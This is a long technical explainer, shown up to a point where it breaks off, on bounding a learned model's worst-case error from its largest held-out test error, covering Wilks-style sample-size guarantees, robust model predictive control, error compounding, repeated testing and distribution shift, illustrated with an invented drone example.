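# Estimating a learned model's worst-case error from its largest test error

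## What the largest test error measures and how it is used

A learned model is a function fitted to data and used in place of a true function that is unknown or takes too long to compute. Engineers use learned models to predict how a robot will move under a given command, estimate a machine's state from sensor readings, and replace simulations that run for hours. No such model is exact, so many users need a number that the error will not exceed. A common way to get one is to run the model on held-out data, meaning cases not used in the fitting, and take the largest error.

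### Definitions and the basic inequality

Write f for the true function and g for the learned model. The error at a point x is the distance between the two outputs, e(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖, which for a single-number output is the absolute difference. The *operating domain* is the set of states, inputs and conditions in which people mean to use the model. The *true worst-case error*, E, is the smallest number that e(x) never exceeds anywhere in the operating domain. The *largest test error*, M, is the maximum of e(x) over N held-out tests. Each test point lies in the domain, so its error is at most E, and so is the largest of them:

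M = max{e(x1), …, e(xN)} ≤ E.

M is thus a lower bound on E, whereas people would like an upper bound. More tests can raise M, but never above E. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, warn that a network's error may be far larger than the maximum on any finite test set.

The inequality requires tests inside the operating domain and errors free of measurement noise. The domain's boundary is a choice that affects the result. Junike and Oesting trained a network to price stock options with strike prices (the price at which the holder may sell) between 40% and 160% of the initial stock price, but tested it only between 50% and 150%, because many machine learning methods do poorly near the edge of their training region. The largest error from that test is relevant to an option with a strike price of 100% but not to one with a strike price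 of 155%, although the network will return a price for both.

### Who needs the number

Robust control uses an error bound most directly. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller predicts the system's path some steps ahead, chooses the inputs that give the best path, applies the first of them and repeats the calculation. The robust version adds an unknown term w to each prediction, so the next state equals g(state, input) + w, where w may take any value in a fixed, bounded set. In *Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds* (2026), w combines approximation errors, disturbances and noise. The designer computes a tube around the planned path, wide enough to contain the real path for every permitted w, and moves the safety limits inward to make room for it. The controller in *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing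 aerial robots* (2025) is based on a tube of this kind.

The proof of safety applies only while the real error stays inside the set, but a set that is much too large makes the controller overcautious or leaves it with no permitted plan. In the collision-avoidance trials of *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025), the vehicle sometimes never reached its goal, in some cases because excessive uncertainty estimates made it overcautious. *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC* (2020) notes that a single fixed bound can also be too conservative because it does not vary with time or place. Designers therefore have reason to prefer a bound close to the errors they have observed over a generous guess.

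People who develop controllers in simulation need a similar measure of the gap between simulator and hardware. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, define this gap over all states and inputs that the simulator represents, so it is a true worst-case error in the sense above. They also state that its sampled version is a lower bound that rises as more samples are taken.

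The last group replaces slow code with a fast approximation, or surrogate. In option pricing, the surrogate's error is money lost on a contract. In control, the slow code may be the MPC optimization, which a neural network imitates. According to *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025), this is safe if the original controller withstands any input disturbance up to ε and the network's error is at most ε over the whole domain, because the system then remains within the controller's feasible region. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026), the designers first choose such an error tolerance and tighten the constraints to suit, then train and test the network. If it fails the test, they enlarge the training set and retrain.

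### Disturbance bounds taken from observed errors

Akella and colleagues used the largest sampled error directly as the disturbance bound. Their simulator was a unicycle model, a hand-written set of equations for planar position and heading, but the calculation would be the same for a learned model. They collected samples on the Robotarium, a remote-access laboratory of small mobile robots. For each sample, they drove a robot to a random place, gave it a random command and compared its state one time step later with the simulator's prediction. The largest discrepancy in 600 samples was 0.198. They then added random disturbances of up to that size to the simulator and searched for a controller that performed well under them.

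The resulting controllers succeeded in all 40 hardware runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on a four-legged robot, where the bound came from 100 samples. These results are encouraging, but the runs are few, and a controller that fails one time in twenty would still pass 40 in a row about 13% of the time. The simulated disturbances were also drawn at random from the permitted set, which is a milder test than applying the worst disturbance at every step.

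Higuchi and Sato (2026) use a more cautious procedure in *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems*. They fit a model to data, use a separate data set to propose a box of possible errors, and then check the box on a third set of independent samples. They accept the box only if the share of errors inside it, minus an allowance for sampling error, reaches a target. The box therefore covers a high proportion of errors but need not cover the largest one. Higuchi and Sato acknowledge that the disturbed model does not strictly represent the true dynamics, and that the guarantee applies to the validation data, not to the path the system follows once the controller is running.

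*Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) extends the maximum to several dimensions. The algorithm starts with a disturbance set known to be too large, then shrinks and shifts it until it just contains every disturbance observed so far. Here the linear model is known and the disturbances come from effects such as the behaviour of a car ahead, but the set is used in the same way as a model-error bound. In car-following simulations, with 300 runs per sample size, the controller stayed within its constraints in 84% of runs when the set came from 10 observations, and in every run when it came from 100 or more.

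The larger samples shrank the region from which the controller could find a plan. All the runs started close to the edge of that region, and the relative speed at the edge fell from about 6.8 with 10 observations to 6.2 with 5,000. A larger observed maximum makes the controller safer but lets it start from fewer states.

Some bounds are based on errors on the training data instead of held-out data. Zhong, del Rio-Chanona and Petsagkourakis (2025), in *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes*, enclose the modelling error in a box, but learn both the model and the box from the same data set. Least-squares fitting chooses coefficients that make the errors on that data small, so those errors tend to be smaller than errors on new cases. Their maximum therefore tends to underestimate the worst-case error even more than the largest error on a held-out test set would.

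### Choices that fix the meaning of the number

Two teams can test the same model on the same data and report very different largest errors, often because they made different decisions that they describe only briefly in their reports.

An average can hide a large individual error. If 1,000 tests have a mean error of 0.01, one of them may have an error of 10 and the others none. Junike and Oesting cite an earlier option-pricing study that reported a mean absolute error of 9.51 × 10⁻⁵ and a mean squared error of 1.65 × 10⁻⁸, but no maximum. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports these kinds of measures separately. Its network reaches an R² score of 0.9999 on 10,000 validation points, which means that the mean squared error is one ten-thousandth of the variance of the output, and the typical error is about 1% of its standard deviation. The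 largest error over the training data is 0.0014, below the permitted 0.01. The bound for the whole domain is higher, at 0.05, which leaves room for larger errors between the data points.

The largest test error can be measured on a model's whole output or on the quantity the engineer needs. Many models return a field, such as the pressure at thousands of points on a wing, while the engineer acts on one number derived from it, such as the lift. Errors of opposite sign cancel in the lift, so its error may be small even when the pressure at one point is badly wrong. The largest pointwise error is therefore needlessly strict for an engineer worried about lift, but an engineer worried about a crack at that point needs it, because the error in lift doesn't show how wrong the pressure is there.

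Vectors with mixed units cause a related problem. The discrepancy of 0.198 in Akella and colleagues' work is a single distance over position and heading. According to their published parameters, a Robotarium robot in the model can move at most 0.007 m and turn at most 0.10 radians in one step, so the discrepancy is probably almost all heading. Yet the disturbance set built from it allows a position error of the same size. Higuchi and Sato avoid this by choosing a separate limit for each component and then checking the limits jointly.

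A test case can be a single prediction, a short sequence or a complete run. Akella and colleagues used one step of 0.033 seconds for the Robotarium, but 100 steps of a millisecond for the four-legged robot, because that robot's model updates ten times a second. The choice also affects what a probability means. If 99% of single-step errors lie within the bound and breaches are independent from step to step, a run of 100 steps will stay within it only about 37% of the time. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* therefore treats a whole closed-loop trajectory as one test case and estimates the probability that the error stays within the bound throughout the run.

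The measured error includes label noise, because engineers usually have only a sensor's measurement of the true output. In *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), the one-step residual is the measured state minus a prediction that starts from an earlier measured state, so both terms contain noise. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) simulates a robot arm for which the true disturbance is known, and the computed residual follows the disturbance's trend but is noticeably noisier.

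A maximum is especially sensitive to measurement noise because the largest measured error tends to occur where noise and model error add up. If the noise were Gaussian, even a perfect model would show a largest error of about three standard deviations of the noise over 300 readings. If the output noise never exceeds ν, the measured maximum lies within ν of the true maximum on the test set. The inequality then becomes M ≤ E + ν, so the measured maximum can exceed the true worst-case error. Smoothing the data reduces the noise but can also flatten a brief, genuine peak.

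### How a one-step error grows

A bound on the error of one step does not directly limit the error of a long prediction, because each prediction starts from the result of the one before. Suppose that the one-step error is at most w everywhere in the domain. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, here the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states that receive the same input. Start the real system and the model from the same state, give both the same inputs, and let d(k) be the distance between them after k steps. During the next step the dynamics stretch the existing distance by a factor of at most L, and the model adds a new error of at most w:

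d(k+1) ≤ L·d(k) + w, with d(0) = 0.

Hence d(1) ≤ w, d(2) ≤ w(L + 1), d(3) ≤ w(L² + L + 1), and in general

d(k) ≤ w(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) = w(L^k − 1)/(L − 1) when L is not 1.

The bound after 20 steps is 20w when L = 1, about 57w when L = 1.1, and about 187w when L = 1.2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a bound on n-step error from the one-step error and the Lipschitz constant. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same order of growth under the name "compounding-error problem".

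The derivation assumes that w also holds at states the model has predicted, but held-out data come only from the real system. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives an example from a simple video game. A model that predicts each pixel from its neighbours produces a faulty image, then must predict the next frame from it. That image could never occur in the game, so held-out data cannot include it. If the derivation uses the learned model's Lipschitz constant instead of that of the true dynamics, w needs to hold only at real states. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound for probabilistic models that uses the smaller of the two constants.

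The formula is also pessimistic. The accumulated error reaches this bound only if the errors point in the most harmful direction at every step and the dynamics stretch distances by the full factor L each time. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*, point out that margins calculated this way can rapidly shrink the set of permitted states, or eliminate it. They instead run their building model forward over many steps, compare the results with the plant (here a detailed simulation of a house), and set a separate margin for each step ahead from the errors they find. This measures the accumulated error directly, but they still report a conflict between stronger certification and keeping the permitted set nonempty over longer horizons.

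Feedback can limit this growth. In the quadrotor case study of *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019), a stabilizing controller makes distances, in a suitably weighted measure, contract by a factor of 0.944 per step. The same sum is then about 7.8w after 10 steps and never exceeds 18w, however long the prediction. The harm from a one-step error of a given size may therefore range from none to severe, depending on the system.

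### An invented example: 299 drone flights

In this invented example, a team has a learned model that predicts a drone's acceleration from its state and rotor commands. Acceleration is a natural choice. *MPC with Learned Residual Dynamics with Application on Omnidirectional MAVs* (Brunner, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides a learned force correction by the drone's mass in its equation for acceleration, so a force error of 0.8 N on a 2 kg drone is an acceleration error of 0.40 m/s². *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) reports its prediction errors in m/s².

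The team makes 299 independent test flights, none of which it used to fit the model. For each flight it compares the predicted and actual acceleration at every logged moment and keeps the largest difference as the flight's score. The largest of the 299 scores is 0.40 m/s². The controller tolerates errors of up to 0.50 m/s², and sensor noise is small enough to ignore.

Each flight counts as one test. If each flight lasted a minute and the drone logged 50 readings a second, the team would have 897,000 readings but still only 299 independent tests, because neighbouring readings share the same wind, battery and manoeuvre. The 0.40 figure is an error in acceleration at one moment, not in position. If an error of that size persisted in one direction and nothing corrected it, the drone would be 0.20 m from its predicted position after one second and 0.80 m after two.

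By the basic inequality, the true worst-case error is at least 0.40. A single flight with a score of 0.55 would have been enough to prove the controller's assumption false, but 299 flights below 0.50 do not prove it true. The worst case may be 0.41, or it may be 2. Whether the team can rely on 0.50 depends on the answers to three questions:

- How many tests did it run? A condition that occurs on one flight in a thousand will probably not appear among 299, so the size of the test limits how rare a failure it can exclude.
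- Where did the tests come from? Flights on calm days give little information about gusts, and the controller may steer the drone into states that the test flights never reached. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) describes one way in which this happens: strong feedback can push the inputs far from those in the training data.
- What gaps did the tests leave? Even a large and well-drawn set of flights may contain no case of, say, a steep descent with a heavy load, and the error there could be larger than any that the team has seen.

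## What the maximum of N independent tests guarantees

How often errors on new cases can exceed the largest test error depends first on the number of tests. The calculation assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the *operating distribution*, the probabilities with which conditions occur in use. Under that assumption, it applies to any learned model, regardless of its number of inputs or the shape of its error distribution.

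### The guarantee and the sample sizes

The *exceedance probability* of a bound is the probability that a new case has an error above it. A team that uses M, the largest of N test errors, as its bound wants M's exceedance probability to be at most some small number p. The team cannot be certain that it is, because the test might by chance contain only easy cases, but it can limit the probability of that happening.

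Let b be the smallest bound whose exceedance probability is at most p. If M is equal to b or larger, its exceedance probability is also at most p. The guarantee can therefore fail only if all N errors lie below b. A single error lies below b with probability at most 1 − p, since every bound lower than b has an exceedance probability above p. All N independent errors lie below b with probability at most (1 − p)^N. Hence the exceedance probability of M is at most p with confidence of at least

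1 − (1 − p)^N.

*Confidence* is the probability, over repeated draws of the test set, that the stated guarantee is true. If 1,000 teams each flew their own 299 test flights, at least about 950 would get a maximum error that no more than 1% of flights exceed. The other teams would get a maximum that is too low, and they could not tell this from their own data.

For confidence C, the required number of tests is the smallest whole number N ≥ ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p). At 95% confidence, this is close to 3/p.

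| Permitted exceedance probability | Tests needed, largest error, 95% confidence | Tests needed, largest error, 99% confidence | Tests needed, second-largest error, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |

Cutting the exceedance probability tenfold takes about ten times as many tests, but the number of tests grows much more slowly as the required confidence rises. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, train networks that score whether a drone or a racing car can still avoid a crash from its current state. They bound the network's error using held-out cases and treat a state as safe only if its score is above that bound. They set the permitted probability of a violation at 0.001 and the probability that the guarantee is false at 10⁻¹⁶.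 If they used the maximum of N tests, those settings would require 36,823 tests, only about 12 times as many as 95% confidence would. However, a figure such as 10⁻¹⁶ accounts only for chance in drawing the tests, and a mistake in the sampling or the code is much more likely.

In the invented drone example, 0.99^299 is 0.0495, so the team can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of flights from the same distribution would score above 0.40 m/s². The same limit applies to the controller's tolerance of 0.50, because any flight above 0.50 is also above 0.40. With lower confidence, the team can state stricter limits from the same 299 flights, such as at most 0.5% of flights with 78% confidence or at most 0.1% with 26%.

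### Using the second-largest error

A team may prefer the second-largest error as its bound, perhaps because it expects an occasional sensor glitch to spoil the maximum. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, give the guarantee for an error of any rank. A bound at the second-largest error fails only if at most one of the N errors reaches b, so its confidence is at least

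1 − (1 − p)^N − N·p·(1 − p)^(N−1).

The second-largest score requires 93 tests to limit its exceedance probability to 5% at 95% confidence, compared with 59 for the largest. With 299 flights, the drone team could limit the exceedance probability of its second-largest score to about 1.6%, compared with 1% for the largest.

Using a lower rank than the maximum requires a larger sample but reduces the variance of the estimate, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). Maxima also tend to lie well above the percentile they are meant to bound. In *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) compared the 59-test maximum with the true 95th percentile of a normal distribution. The maximum gave 2.313 against a true value of 1.645, an overestimate of 41%, and they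 warn that the results may be overly conservative. The overestimate matters to someone who wants the 95th percentile, but much less to someone who wants the worst case, which is higher than both numbers.

The team must choose the rank before it sees the errors. If it drops the largest error only when that error is inconvenient, it can claim only the 1.6% limit, even when it keeps that error.

### One new case and many new cases

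The average risk for one new case is simpler to calculate. If the N tests and the new case are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each of the N + 1 cases is equally likely to have the largest error. The new case's error therefore exceeds M with probability 1/(N + 1), as Junike and Oesting also show. For the drone, this is 1/300, or 0.33%.

The 0.33% is an average over all the test sets the team might have drawn. The 1% is a limit that holds for 95% of those test sets. Statisticians call M a *prediction limit* when they use it for a statement about one new case, averaged over test sets, and a *tolerance limit* when they state, with a given confidence, what proportion of all cases it covers. An operator with many flights ahead needs the tolerance limit, since one low value of M would affect all of them.

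The argument from symmetry extends to R later cases. The largest error among all N + R cases is equally likely to be at any position, so it falls among the later cases with probability

R/(N + R).

If the drone makes 10,000 flights after its 299 tests, the probability that at least one scores above 0.40 is 10,000/10,299, or 97%. The expected number of such flights is 10,000/300, or about 33. If the exceedance probability is at its 1% limit, the expected number is 100. Some or all of the flights above 0.40 may stay below the controller's tolerance of 0.50, but how many cannot be determined from the 299 tests.

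An operator who wants a 95% chance that none of 10,000 flights will have an error above the test maximum would need 190,000 test flights, or 19 for every flight in operation. The same problem affects large tests of fast functions, because people also use these functions more often. Junike and Oesting tested their option-pricing network on sets of 100,000 contracts and note that traders typically trade millions. Among a million new contracts from the same distribution, about ten on average would have errors above the maximum from one such set, and the probability of at least one is 91%.

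Repeating the test is also likely to change the maximum. Pál and Makai's *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* calls it a remarkable weakness of the method used in nuclear safety that a second search for the limit gives a higher value with non-negligible probability. For two tests of equal size, that probability is one half by symmetry, so another 299 drone flights would be as likely as not to contain a score above 0.40. This is consistent with the guarantee, which permits some later cases to exceed M, but a regulator should not treat 0.40 as a fixed property of the model.

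### From nuclear safety to robust control

The result is much older than learned models. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) traces the method to a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks, and its use in nuclear engineering to the German safety institute GRS at the beginning of the 1990s.

Nuclear engineers use this guarantee to study accidents they can only simulate, such as a loss of coolant. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) examines one criterion, which requires the temperature of the metal tube around the fuel to stay at or below 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95%. Analysts run the simulation 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and take the highest temperature. If it is no more than 1,200 °C, they can claim with 95% confidence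 that the criterion is met. Hallee and Metzroth describe this "95/95" rule as common in the industry.

The rule bounds the simulation's output, which may differ from the real reactor's. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* examines how far the claims hold for the real system when the simulation has errors, and concludes that the method is still a robust way to provide assurance. Users of learned models cannot assume this, because the gap between model and reality is what they are trying to bound. If they run the 59 tests against another simulator, they bound the difference between the two programs and still need a bound on the simulator's error.

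A guarantee of this kind can hold for every distribution only if it is based on ranked observations. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* credits the proof to Robbins. In the paper's example of 100 runs, the interval between the smallest and largest outputs contains at least 95.3% of the distribution, with 95% confidence. If only the upper limit matters, the same runs show with the same confidence that at least about 97% of the distribution lies below the largest output. Assuming a shape for the error distribution could support a stronger claim from the same data, but the claim would then depend on that assumption being correct.

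Control engineers took up the method in the 1990s because the exact worst case of an uncertain system can be impractical to compute. Chen and Zhou cite Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, as well as Khargonekar and Tikku, for bounds on how many random samples are needed to estimate it. Chen and Zhou extended the results to distributions with jumps, which arise when a quantity has the same value over a whole region. Learned models can produce such jumps too, because many cases have exactly the same error if the model's output and the true output both saturate. The guarantee still holds, and the true confidence may be higher than the formula gives.

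*Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-ROMULOC* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to the attitude control of a French satellite. Its example command allows a 10% probability of exceedance and a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee is false, for which the formula gives 132 samples. This number does not depend on how many parameters are uncertain, because the proof uses only each sample's final performance measure.

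Chamanbaz and colleagues call sampling "optimistic", because untested cases may be worse, and call guaranteed mathematical bounds "pessimistic". In their results for one controller on a simplified satellite model, the largest sampled amplification of a disturbance was 1.01 and the mathematical upper bound was 1.5, so the model's true worst case lies between those values.

The *scenario approach* generalizes the result from a single number to the solution of an optimization problem. An engineer draws N random cases and finds the cheapest solution that satisfies the constraint from each. For convex problems with a unique solution and d decision variables, a theorem that Akella and colleagues adapt from Campi and Garatti limits the probability that the solution violates the constraint in more than a share p of new cases:

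probability ≤ Σ C(N, i)·p^i·(1 − p)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from N. To find the largest error in this way, look for the smallest number r that is at least as large as every sampled error. There is one decision variable, so the sum has one term, (1 − p)^N, which is the earlier result.

When two variables have separate bounds, the formula is the same as for the second-largest error. Suppose the drone team sets separate bounds for horizontal and vertical acceleration errors, each equal to the largest error in that direction. It then needs 93 tests, not 59, to claim that at least 95% of flights satisfy both bounds. Pál and Makai give a separate form of Wilks's formula for two or more outputs that each have a limit. The team can avoid the extra tests by combining the two errors into one score before testing.

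### A bound on the gap between simulator and robot

Akella and colleagues applied the one-variable result to their robot experiments. The largest discrepancy in 600 samples from the Robotarium's small wheeled robots was 0.198. They claimed with 95% confidence that this value exceeds at least 99.5% of discrepancies, and the formula supports the claim, since 0.995^600 is 0.049. For the four-legged robot, 100 samples were enough to claim 97% at the same confidence.

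They took some care to make the samples independent. After each robot reached a random position, they gave it a random command and held that command for about 1.7 seconds on the wheeled robots and one second on the four-legged robot, so that the next journey began from a nearly random place. They describe the result as independent sampling from an unknown distribution. Some headings may have been more common than others, because they chose the position at random but let the approach path determine the heading. The guarantee applies to the distribution of states and commands they sampled, which may differ from the one the finished controller produces.

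To check the claim, Akella and colleagues collected 2,400 observations on the wheeled robots, including the original 600, and found that 0.198 was above the 99.5th percentile of the full set. The check was slightly lenient because none of the first 600 could exceed 0.198, their own maximum. If all the errors came from one distribution, about three of the other 1,800 would be expected to exceed 0.198, with a 75% chance that at least one would. The result agrees with the theorem, but a single test set cannot show whether the guarantee holds for 95% of test sets drawn this way.

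The guarantee also covers only one prediction step. A simulated run could last 200 steps, so a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound at each step would allow an average of one such error per run. The later successes on hardware therefore depended on something besides the guarantee, such as the controller's ability to recover from an occasional larger error.

Akella and colleagues used the same formula to test the controllers in simulation. They accepted a controller if its lowest safety score in a set of random scenarios showed at least 99% success with 95% confidence. They give the number of scenarios as 500 in the text and 300 in a figure caption, but either is enough for one controller.

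However, they tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot, and each set gave a poor controller another chance to pass. With ten controllers and 500 scenarios, the probability that any controller with a success rate below 99% passes is at most 6.6%. With 300 scenarios, this limit rises to 49%. They also ran 20,000 scenarios on the final controllers, and the results agreed with the claimed success rates. This larger simulation is better evidence for the chosen controllers than the original test.

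### Validation that permits some failures

A test based on the maximum finds a bound from the data, but sometimes the designer has already fixed the bound and wants to know how often the model stays within it. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a model predictive controller for a simulated chemical reactor. The network's error had to stay within 0.0051, the largest error the original controller could withstand.

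Each test was a whole trajectory from a random starting state to a region where a simple controller could safely take over. A trajectory passed only if the network met the tolerance at every state on it. The states within a trajectory are correlated, but this is not a problem because the starting states are independent.

Hertneck and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the true pass rate. If N independent trials each either pass or fail, the observed pass rate differs from the true rate by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). They tested 34,980 trajectories, and 99.87% passed. At 99% confidence, ε is 0.87 percentage points, so the true pass rate is at least 99%.

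A test that required every trajectory to pass would need only 459 trajectories to support the same claim. But it would reject a good network, with a true pass rate of 99.87%, about 45% of the time. The method of Hertneck and colleagues can accept a network even if some trajectories fail.

Hoeffding's inequality needs far more trials than necessary to gain that tolerance when failures are rare. For a claim of 99% at 95% confidence, it requires 18,445 trials even if none fails, compared with 299 for the maximum. A pass rate of 99.87% means about 45 failures among the 34,980 trajectories. From the same data, an exact binomial calculation limits the true failure rate to about 0.2% at 99% confidence, compared with 1% from Hoeffding's inequality.

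The procedure also breaks an assumption of Hoeffding's inequality, that the number of trials is fixed in advance. The algorithm adds trajectories and repeats the check until it succeeds or reaches a maximum number. If it fails, the designers retrain the network and start again. Each repeat is another chance to pass by luck, so the stated 99% confidence is too high unless the designers correct for the repeats. The conclusion still seems safe in this case, because the exact calculation gives a limit on the failure rate of about 0.2% even with a correction for ten checks.

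### What breaks the guarantee

The proof multiplies N probabilities together, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Suppose the drone team made its 299 flights on 30 days, about ten a day. Flights on the same day share the weather, the calibration of the sensors and perhaps the pilot. If these conditions completely determined the error, the team would have only 30 independent tests, and its limit at 95% confidence would be 9.5% instead of 1%. The real limit is probably between those values. The team can treat each day as one test and make the safer claim, or spread its flights over more days.

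The proof also requires the team to fix the model before the test. Suppose the first test gave a maximum of 0.55, above the controller's tolerance. The team adds the worst flights to the training data, refits the model and obtains 0.40 on the same 299 flights. The formula does not apply to this 0.40, because the team has changed the model to suit those flights, and its errors on them may be smaller than on new ones. The same is true if the team instead adjusts a setting until the test maximum is low enough.

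Using fresh flights for every attempt solves most of the problem, but the team must still allow for the number of attempts. With three attempts of 299 flights each, the probability that a model with an exceedance probability above 1% passes at least once could be as high as 15%. To keep this probability below 5%, the team would need 408 flights per attempt.

Choosing the best of several models on a shared test set has a similar effect. If the team tests K models and picks the one with the smallest maximum, it needs the guarantee to hold for whichever model it picks. The probability that it fails for at least one of the K models is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, K(1 − p)^N. For 95% confidence, N must therefore satisfy

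K(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05.

With K = 20 and p = 1%, this requires 597 tests instead of 299. If the team used only 299, the sum would be 0.99, and the guaranteed confidence would be only about 1%. If all 20 models had the same error distribution and their errors were independent, the smallest of the 20 maxima would have an exceedance probability above 1% in 64% of such tests. Real models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same cases, so this percentage would usually be lower.

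The number of tests needed grows slowly with K. Choosing among 1,000 models would take 986. The team could instead use 298 of its 597 flights to choose a model and the other 299 to test the chosen one. For 20 models, this takes the same number of flights, and the team doesn't have to count the variants it tried, which people often fail to record.

Even when the tests are independent, the guarantee applies only to the distribution they were drawn from, which may differ from operating conditions. If all 299 flights took place in calm air, the 1% limit would apply only to flights in calm air.

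### Large exceedances and very rare failures

The guarantee limits how often errors exceed M, but not how far they exceed it. Two drone models could have identical errors on the 299 test flights. On flights where the error exceeds M, one model might have errors of 0.41 and the other errors of 2, and the calculation would give the same 1% limit for both. To estimate how large those errors are, the team would need a model of the distribution's tail or some knowledge of how the error varies between tests.

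Testing can miss a rare fault. Suppose that a certain combination of load and descent occurs on 0.2% of flights and makes the learned model badly wrong. The probability that 299 independent flights include no such case is 0.998^299, or 55%, so the team would more likely than not report a low maximum. Its 1% claim would be true, but the fault would still occur on about 20 of the next 10,000 flights. The team would need 1,497 test flights to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) reports that 90 random runs on an artificial device with some unsafe states revealed no violation in 45% of trials.

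If an error could kill people, even 0.1% may be far too high. To show with 95% confidence that at most one flight in a million exceeds the bound, the team would need about three million flights, which would take 82 years at 100 a day. Civil aviation often uses a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing whether a system meets that target would require about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

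Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year, pointing out that after a long period without failure, the chance of another equally long one is only about even. The formula R/(N + R) also gives one half when the number of later cases, R, equals the number of tests, N.

Using two redundant learned models would reduce the number of tests needed if their failures were independent. About 95,000 tests could show that each model exceeds its bound at most once in some 31,600 cases, and with independent failures, both would fail together only about once in a billion cases. But Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence at these very low failure rates. Directly testing how often both models fail together would again take about three billion cases, and models trained on the same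 data are likely to share weaknesses.

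## Checking whether the test set represents operating conditions

The 1% limit on the drone's errors applies to flights drawn in the same way as the 299 test flights. If the drone later flies in different conditions, more of its errors may exceed 0.40 m/s², and further test flights of the original kind will not reveal this. A test set is *representative* if its cases come from the operating distribution, or from one close enough to it for the claim being made. Two inequalities show how close the distributions must be.

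### How the guarantee changes with the distribution

Let P be the test distribution, Q the operating distribution, and S the set of conditions in which the model's error exceeds M. The N tests give an upper bound on P(S), but the operator needs an upper bound on Q(S).

The *density ratio* at a condition x is q(x)/p(x), which measures how much more often x occurs in operation than in the test. Suppose that it is never more than B. Then q(x) ≤ B·p(x) for every condition in S, and adding up over S gives

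Q(S) = Σ q(x) ≤ Σ B·p(x) = B·P(S).

For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. The operating exceedance probability is thus at most the test one multiplied by the largest density ratio.

The second inequality uses the *total variation distance*, TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of conditions. Since S is one such set, the difference between Q(S) and P(S) is at most TV, so

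Q(S) ≤ P(S) + TV.

Both results hold with the same confidence as the limit on P(S), and neither requires the team to know where the large errors are. They assume that the error in a given condition is the same in operation as in the test.

Suppose that strong wind occurs on 2% of the drone team's test flights but on 20% of flights in operation, and that flights within each wind class are otherwise alike. The density ratio is 10 in strong wind and about 0.8 in lighter wind, so B is 10 and the 1% limit rises to 10%. The total variation distance is 0.18, which gives a looser limit of 19%. The 10% limit cannot be improved without more information, because the model's error could exceed 0.40 on half of all strong-wind flights and on no others. The exceedance probability would then be exactly 1% in the test and 10% in operation.

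Total variation is more useful when a condition never occurs in the test, because the density ratio is then infinite. If 3% of operational flights take place in rain, none of the test flights did, and the dry flights are alike in testing and operation, the limit rises from 1% to about 4%. The same mismatch raises a stricter limit by a larger factor. A team that flew 2,995 dry flights to establish a limit of 0.1% could claim only about 3.1% in operation.

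### What six flights in strong wind can show

Of the 299 test flights, six took place in strong wind, and none scored above 0.40. With only six flights, the formula for the largest of N tests limits the probability of scoring above 0.40 in strong wind to 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, at 95% confidence. At that confidence level, the team can't rule out that more than a third of flights in strong wind would score above 0.40.

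These counts give a slightly tighter limit on the exceedance rate in operation than the density ratio does. Even a low rate of exceedances in lighter wind would probably have shown up in the 293 flights there, so in the worst case consistent with the data, all exceedances occur in strong wind. A 39% exceedance rate on the 20% of flights in strong wind amounts to 7.9% of all flights.

To return to a 1% limit in operation, the team must reduce the limit in strong wind to 5%. This takes 59 strong-wind flights, 53 more than it has. If the team kept flying in its original mix of weather, it would need about 2,950 flights in total to collect 59 in strong wind. If any new flight scores above 0.40, the guarantee will apply to that higher maximum.

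### How test sets become unrepresentative

Convenience is a common cause of unrepresentative test sets. A team makes its test flights near its own building, on dry days and during working hours, because this is cheap and the pilots are available. Customers may fly at dusk, between buildings or over water.

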